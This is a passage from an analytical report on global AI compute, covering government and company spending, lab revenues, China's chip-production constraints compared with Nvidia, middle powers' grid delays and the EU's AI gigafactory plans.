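Governments spend far less than companies. Stanford HAI estimates that the American federal government spent $20.4 billion on AI between 2013 and 2024, and that European governments committed $3.7 billion. Britain accounted for $1.6 billion of the European total, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million.

The apparent American lead of more than 5 to 1 comes mostly from grants, which make up $15.9 billion of the American total but are missing from the European figure because comparable records do not exist. The United States spent $3.9 billion on contracts, almost the same as Europe's $3.7 billion. Even that comparison overstates Europe's spending, since many European records give the maximum value of a contract instead of the amount paid.

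Britain's contracts come to about 40% of the American total, although it has about a fifth of the population. For 2023 alone, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025) gave $831 million in contracts for the United States, $263 million for Britain, $50 million for Germany and $18 million for France. The cumulative series in the 2026 edition implies about $640 million for the United States that year. Because the figures can change this much between editions, small differences between countries are not meaningful.

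Little of the US government's AI spending pays for the kind of infrastructure that hyperscalers build. The National Science Foundation and the health department each provide roughly 40% of the grants, and the Department of Defense accounts for about three-quarters of spending through contracts and similar agreements. Federal AI spending totaled $5.9 billion in 2024, which was about 5% of American private AI investment that year and less than the four companies spend on capital expenditure in three days at the late-2026 rate.

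Public money can matter more for the middle powers, whose private spending is smaller. By 2025 Europe and Central Asia had 44 AI supercomputers with full or partial public ownership, up from 3 in 2018, largely because of a joint European programme. North America had 41 and China had 85. These counts do not measure computing capacity, and most of the world's large-scale AI computing capacity is in private clusters.

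### Revenue

Whether companies can sustain this spending depends largely on their revenue. Around the start of 2026, OpenAI had annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $25 billion, Anthropic $19 billion, France's Mistral $400 million and China's Z.ai $53 million. Stanford HAI treats these figures as a rough guide because they come from company statements and press reports that use different accounting methods. But those differences could not plausibly explain why OpenAI's revenue is about 60 times Mistral's and over 400 times Z.ai's.

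OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on compute in 2025. Mistral's revenue for a whole year would have paid for nine days of that.

A company can spend far more than its revenue if investors are willing to cover the difference. xAI had annualised revenue of only $428 million, barely more than Mistral's, yet it carried out the largest known training run. American start-ups can do this more easily because investors give them much more money, but this also makes them vulnerable if investors lose confidence.

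China's large technology companies earn much more from AI than its start-ups do. According to DoNews' *百度：资本支出将严格聚焦于AI能力，AI云收入增速将保持在80%以上*, Baidu's AI businesses brought in 13.2 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $7.5 billion a year. Alibaba's AI-related cloud products brought in 17.9 billion yuan in a quarter, or about $10 billion a year. Part of Alibaba's revenue comes from renting computing power to other AI laboratories, so it resembles Amazon's cloud revenue more than OpenAI's revenue.

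Alibaba's division for AI models and applications, which includes its Qwen chatbot, is the closer match to OpenAI. Its revenue was 4.4 billion yuan in the quarter, or about $2.5 billion a year, one-tenth of what OpenAI had reached at the start of 2026. The division lost 10.5 billion yuan, more than the 8.8 billion yuan that Alibaba's cloud business earned, both before interest, tax and some other items. Alibaba can absorb this loss because the whole group earned 32.6 billion yuan on the same measure, much of it from online shopping. Mistral has no profitable parent company, so it must cover its losses with money from investors in France, where all AI companies together received $4.4 billion in 2025.

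## Can the gap be closed?

China has plenty of electricity, but it cannot legally buy the best AI chips and cannot yet make enough of its own. Most middle powers can buy the best chips, but they have less money to spend on them, and many take longer to supply a data centre with power.

### China's chip production

The case that China's gap is structural rests mainly on Huawei, which accounts for about 80% of the AI compute produced in China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so its output would come to 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's to 880,000, less than 4% as much. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei, its output would be only 6% of Nvidia's.

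The immediate limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside a chip's processor and feeds it data. Chinese companies stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American export controls took effect, and that stock should run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, only recently began producing HBM in quantity, so only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will have Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, which limits them mostly to the first stage of answering a user, when the model reads the prompt.

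If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. This estimate is closer to a lower bound than a forecast because it excludes smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory. In 2026, chips with Chinese memory, whether HBM or slower types, should provide about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output.

More memory alone would not close the gap. The table shows how far ahead of Huawei Nvidia would be if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

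| Nvidia relative to Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute produced | about 200 times | about 100 times |

China's memory production should grow quickly, but Nvidia's chips should improve faster than Huawei's. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the lithography machines that print the smallest circuits. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the Taiwanese company TSMC fits into Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects that ratio to last through 2030.

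Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is slower than its predecessor, the 910C. The 950 is about 50% as fast as an H100, compared with 76% for the 910C. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processors, which Huawei obtained despite the export controls. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, and Huawei probably made the 950's processors smaller because smaller ones are less likely to contain a defect.

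### The case for China catching up

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is "right behind us". He had a commercial reason to say so, since Nvidia wanted permission to sell more chips there. But *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) offers some support for his view. It reports that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 and only three times as fast in 2025.

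That trend has since reversed. In H100-equivalents, Nvidia's B300 is about five times as fast as the Ascend 950. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead on 4-bit calculations, which Nvidia's newer chips do especially quickly, to grow from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold in 2027.

Electricity is China's clearest advantage. China generated nearly two and a half times as much as the United States in 2024, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Cheap and plentiful power makes it easier to run inefficient chips, but it cannot make up for a shortage of chips. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger data centre, all the AI chips that Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 1.8 GW, around 0.2% of China's average electricity generation. China could therefore gain from its power surplus mainly if power shortages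 stopped American companies from using the chips they buy, and those companies can also build data centres abroad.

Huawei also compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system links up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. This can work well if software keeps most communication between neighbouring chips, but Huawei has not published measurements of how well distant chips communicate. Its software is also less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. More use by Chinese laboratories would expose such faults and help Huawei fix them, so the software disadvantage may shrink sooner than the manufacturing one.

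Renting chips abroad is the quickest way to narrow the gap. Chinese companies rent an estimated 1 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres, more than Huawei's output for 2026. Renting gives China more computing power to use but doesn't make it self-sufficient, because it depends on American rules that Washington could tighten.

China's own chip production could matter more by 2030. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI assumes that China increases its HBM production capacity 18-fold in four years. Huawei would then make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. But if Nvidia's output kept doubling every year after 2028, Huawei would still make only 3% to 5% as much as Nvidia in 2030, about the same as today. Whether the gap narrows therefore depends as much on Nvidia's growth slowing as on Huawei's success.

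Huawei hopes to get around its lack of advanced lithography after 2030 by stacking layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It already does this in a phone chip and plans to do it in AI chips in 2030. Large chips are much harder to stack because each is more likely to contain a defect. A defect rate that left 70% of phone chips usable would leave only 12% of full-size AI processors usable, and about 1% of randomly matched pairs. Nvidia also expects to ship stacked chips in 2028, made with a more advanced process. LogicFolding could free Huawei from its lithography limit, but it gives little reason to expect Huawei to overtake Nvidia soon after 2030.

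### Does less compute mean worse models?

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index put the American lead in model performance at 2.7% in March 2026. It used ratings based on people's choices between two models' answers, in which the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. The percentage difference means little because the rating scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the lead to 1.6% without changing how often people are predicted to prefer one model over another.

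The 39-point difference is more informative. Under the standard formula for such ratings, 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), users would be expected to prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons and the Chinese model in the other 44%. But both models can handle many everyday questions, so the votes may understate the difference on hard tasks.

China's average lag of seven months on Epoch AI's capabilities index is also small next to the gap in compute. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, or 2.6-fold in seven months, but the largest known American training run in mid-2025 used 14 times as much compute as the largest known Chinese one. Chinese laboratories therefore seem to get more from each unit of compute. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) attributes this to their more efficient training methods and China's large supply of AI researchers. Grok 4's training run was unusually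 large, so it may also exaggerate the compute gap.

These comparisons miss some disadvantages of having less compute, because developers also need chips to run experiments and serve users. Blablová and Rahman expect Chinese developers to keep training frontier models, but at a higher cost that puts them at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade. The seven-month lag could grow if progress depends more on large numbers of experiments. If new methods keep spreading between laboratories within months, Chinese models may stay close in quality while China remains far behind in the amount of AI it can run.

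### What holds the middle powers back

The middle powers lack AI investment more than they lack wealth. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that Europe's listed companies are worth about €16 trillion and that Norway's state fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. American capital markets are deeper, however, and American companies finance most data centres. European investors could pay for more computing capacity, but they would need to expect a good return.

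The Carnegie researchers modelled a 100 MW data centre in ten countries to see what determines that return. The American one is worth about $10 billion over twelve years. Doubling its electricity price would reduce that value by $441 million, while a one-year delay would reduce it by about $550 million. Energy prices therefore explain less of the return than people often assume. Chips and other computing equipment make up around 80% of capital costs, and their prices are similar everywhere.

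Slow grids do more harm. The researchers estimate that a large project takes 22 months from approval to operation in the United Arab Emirates and 24 months in the United States, but 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. If delays cost as much in Germany as in the United States, Germany's extra 18 months would cost about $800 million. These estimates are uncertain and leave out early planning and land permits, but they suggest that governments could remove part of the disadvantage. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second among the ten countries.

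The Gulf states can build quickly because their governments can order state utilities to prioritise AI, but war has made building there riskier. Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026, and in the model a long war would drop the Emirates from first place to sixth.

Dependence on foreign companies is harder to remove. Sieker cites an estimate that companies based in the United States or China operate 95% of commercially available AI compute. A middle power that hosts an American data centre can tax it, regulate it and require it to work with local partners, but does not control the models trained there. Even a locally owned data centre would usually need American chips.

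The United States also depends on some middle powers. Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most advanced chipmaking equipment, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung supply Nvidia with high-bandwidth memory. This gives their governments some bargaining power over access to chips, although using it could hurt their exporters.

### Pooling chips, money and sites

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a "compute coalition", a loose network of democracies led by the United States. Members would speed up approvals for each other's projects, invest together in parts of the supply chain and agree on AI security standards. Canada could offer hydropower, northern Europe wind power and cool climates, and Australia solar power. With India included, the group would generate far more electricity than China.

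The proposal would do more to keep China behind than to bring the middle powers level with the United States. American companies would probably own much of the new capacity, so a host country could gain data centres, tax revenue and influence without gaining a leading AI laboratory. Middle powers could also work together without the United States, as France and the United Arab Emirates are doing in a data centre venture worth over $30 billion. The Carnegie researchers doubt that such groups would be large enough or could replace American technology.

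It is hard for a region to increase its share of the world's AI computing power while others are building too. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that European capacity will grow from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031. Europe's share of the world total would rise from roughly 5% today to 8% in 2028, then fall back to just over 5%. Countries outside Europe, excluding the United States and China, would together reach about 11%.

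With a much more ambitious policy, Europe could reach 15% by 2031. That would take about 35 GW more than the default forecast, which would cost roughly $1 trillion at Colossus 2's cost per megawatt. Most of the gain would come out of the American share, because chip factories are already working near full capacity and more chips for Europe would mean fewer elsewhere.

The same forecast puts China's share of the electrical power used for AI at about 15% in 2031, up from 11%. Its share of computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, is only about 5% today. If the difference in chip efficiency stayed the same, 15% of the electrical power would provide about 7% of the computing power.

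### How fast a country would have to grow

A country can quickly expand its AI computing power and still fall behind if the rest of the world expands faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world installed 2.7 times as much new AI compute in 2025 as in 2024, and that current spending suggests growth of two to three times a year. If annual installations grow 2.5-fold each year, they will be 2.5³, or 15.6, times as large after three years. To double its share of new capacity in that time, a country would have to increase its own annual installations 31-fold, which means multiplying them by 2.5 × 2^(1/3), or about 3.15, each year. If the world kept up its 2025 rate of 2.7, the country would have to multiply them by 3.4 each year.

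Epoch AI says that chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that continues, the country's annual spending would have to rise about 14-fold in three years instead of 31-fold. Even with that increase, its share of all installed compute would not quite double, going from 2% to about 3.5%, for example, because the total includes older chips.

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, so growth of 3.15 times a year is possible for a single company. No middle power is known to have sustained that rate across its whole economy. But if world growth slowed to 1.25 times a year, as Europe 2031 forecasts by 2031, a middle power could double its share of the world's compute in three years by growing about 1.6 times a year.

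### Matching a laboratory or a country

Epoch AI calculated from OpenAI's disclosed electrical capacity that the company used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This was 10% to 15% of the AI compute operating worldwide, depending on how long chips take to enter service after they are sold. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world total.

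Colossus 2 cost an estimated $32,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, matching OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents would cost about $55 billion. The table shows the cost of other targets at the same price.

| Target | H100-equivalents | Cost at Colossus 2's price |
|---|---|---|
| Seven EU gigafactories, minimum first phase | 220,000 | $7 billion |
| Seven EU gigafactories, minimum full size | 600,000 | $19 billion |
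| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | $55 billion |
| China, end of 2025, with smuggled chips | under 2 million | under $64 billion |
| Google, end of 2025 | about 5 million | $160 billion |
| Five American hyperscalers, end of 2025 | about 14 million | $460 billion |

A middle power that matched OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would have had about as much as all of China, but far less than the United States. The $55 billion is less than the four largest American spenders invest in a month in 2026, but over 12 times what French AI companies raised from private investors in 2025.

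OpenAI's computing power is also still growing. Another fourfold increase would bring it to nearly 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and matching that would cost about $170 billion even after a 30% improvement in chip value. A new laboratory could avoid the upfront cost by renting, as OpenAI does, but it would compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for scarce capacity. Hourly rental prices had already risen about 30% in the first months of 2026.

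### The EU gigafactories

The EU's main attempt to catch up is a plan for large AI data centres called gigafactories. The original plan had five sites with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each. There are now to be as many as seven sites, but most will be smaller. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a preliminary outline from the EU's supercomputing body, sets initial minimums of 25,000 H100-equivalents for each of four medium sites and 40,000 for each of three large ones. The sites would later expand to 75,000 and 100,000 respectively.

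If all seven were built at the minimum size, together they would have about 35% of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025, or a little over half of what Colossus 2 has now. Bidders may propose more than the minimum. According to the European Commission, companies that expressed interest in 2025 expected to buy at least three million processors in total, but their expressions of interest were not commitments to build.

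Europe might also have to pay more than $55 billion to match OpenAI. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the Commission estimates each gigafactory will need at least €4 billion to €5 billion. Seven sites of minimum size would therefore cost about €47,000 to €58,000 per H100-equivalent, well above Colossus 2's $32,000. The difference would be smaller if the sites were larger than the minimum.

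Construction of the EU's AI gigafactories has not begun. The EU opened bidding in July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. No bids had arrived by 22 October, when the EU moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids by then is only weak evidence of low demand, since bidders often wait until the last days, and a group including Nokia and the cloud company Nscale announced in November that it would bid. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) kept the December deadline for large sites but gave bidders for medium sites until 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish approving their contributions.

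The EU plans to choose the winners in early 2027 and expects them to start operating within 18 months, so the first sites would open around the second half of 2028 and expand to full size later. OpenAI expects its electrical capacity at the end of 2027 to be more than five times what it was at the end of 2025.

Most of the headline €30 billion is also uncertain. Only about €1 billion of EU funding is firm, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), and member states should match it. Another €4 billion from the EU, with equal national contributions, depends on a budget that governments have not yet agreed. Private investors would have to provide the remaining €20 billion.

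Those investors need customers. Sieker argues that only leading AI laboratories create enough demand to fill such large sites and that Europe has just one, Mistral. He recommends serving many smaller companies and researchers instead, which could spread the use of AI but would not by itself produce a rival to OpenAI. Foreign hyperscalers could also fill the sites, since the preliminary tender rules let them become major customers and keep operational control over the capacity they use.
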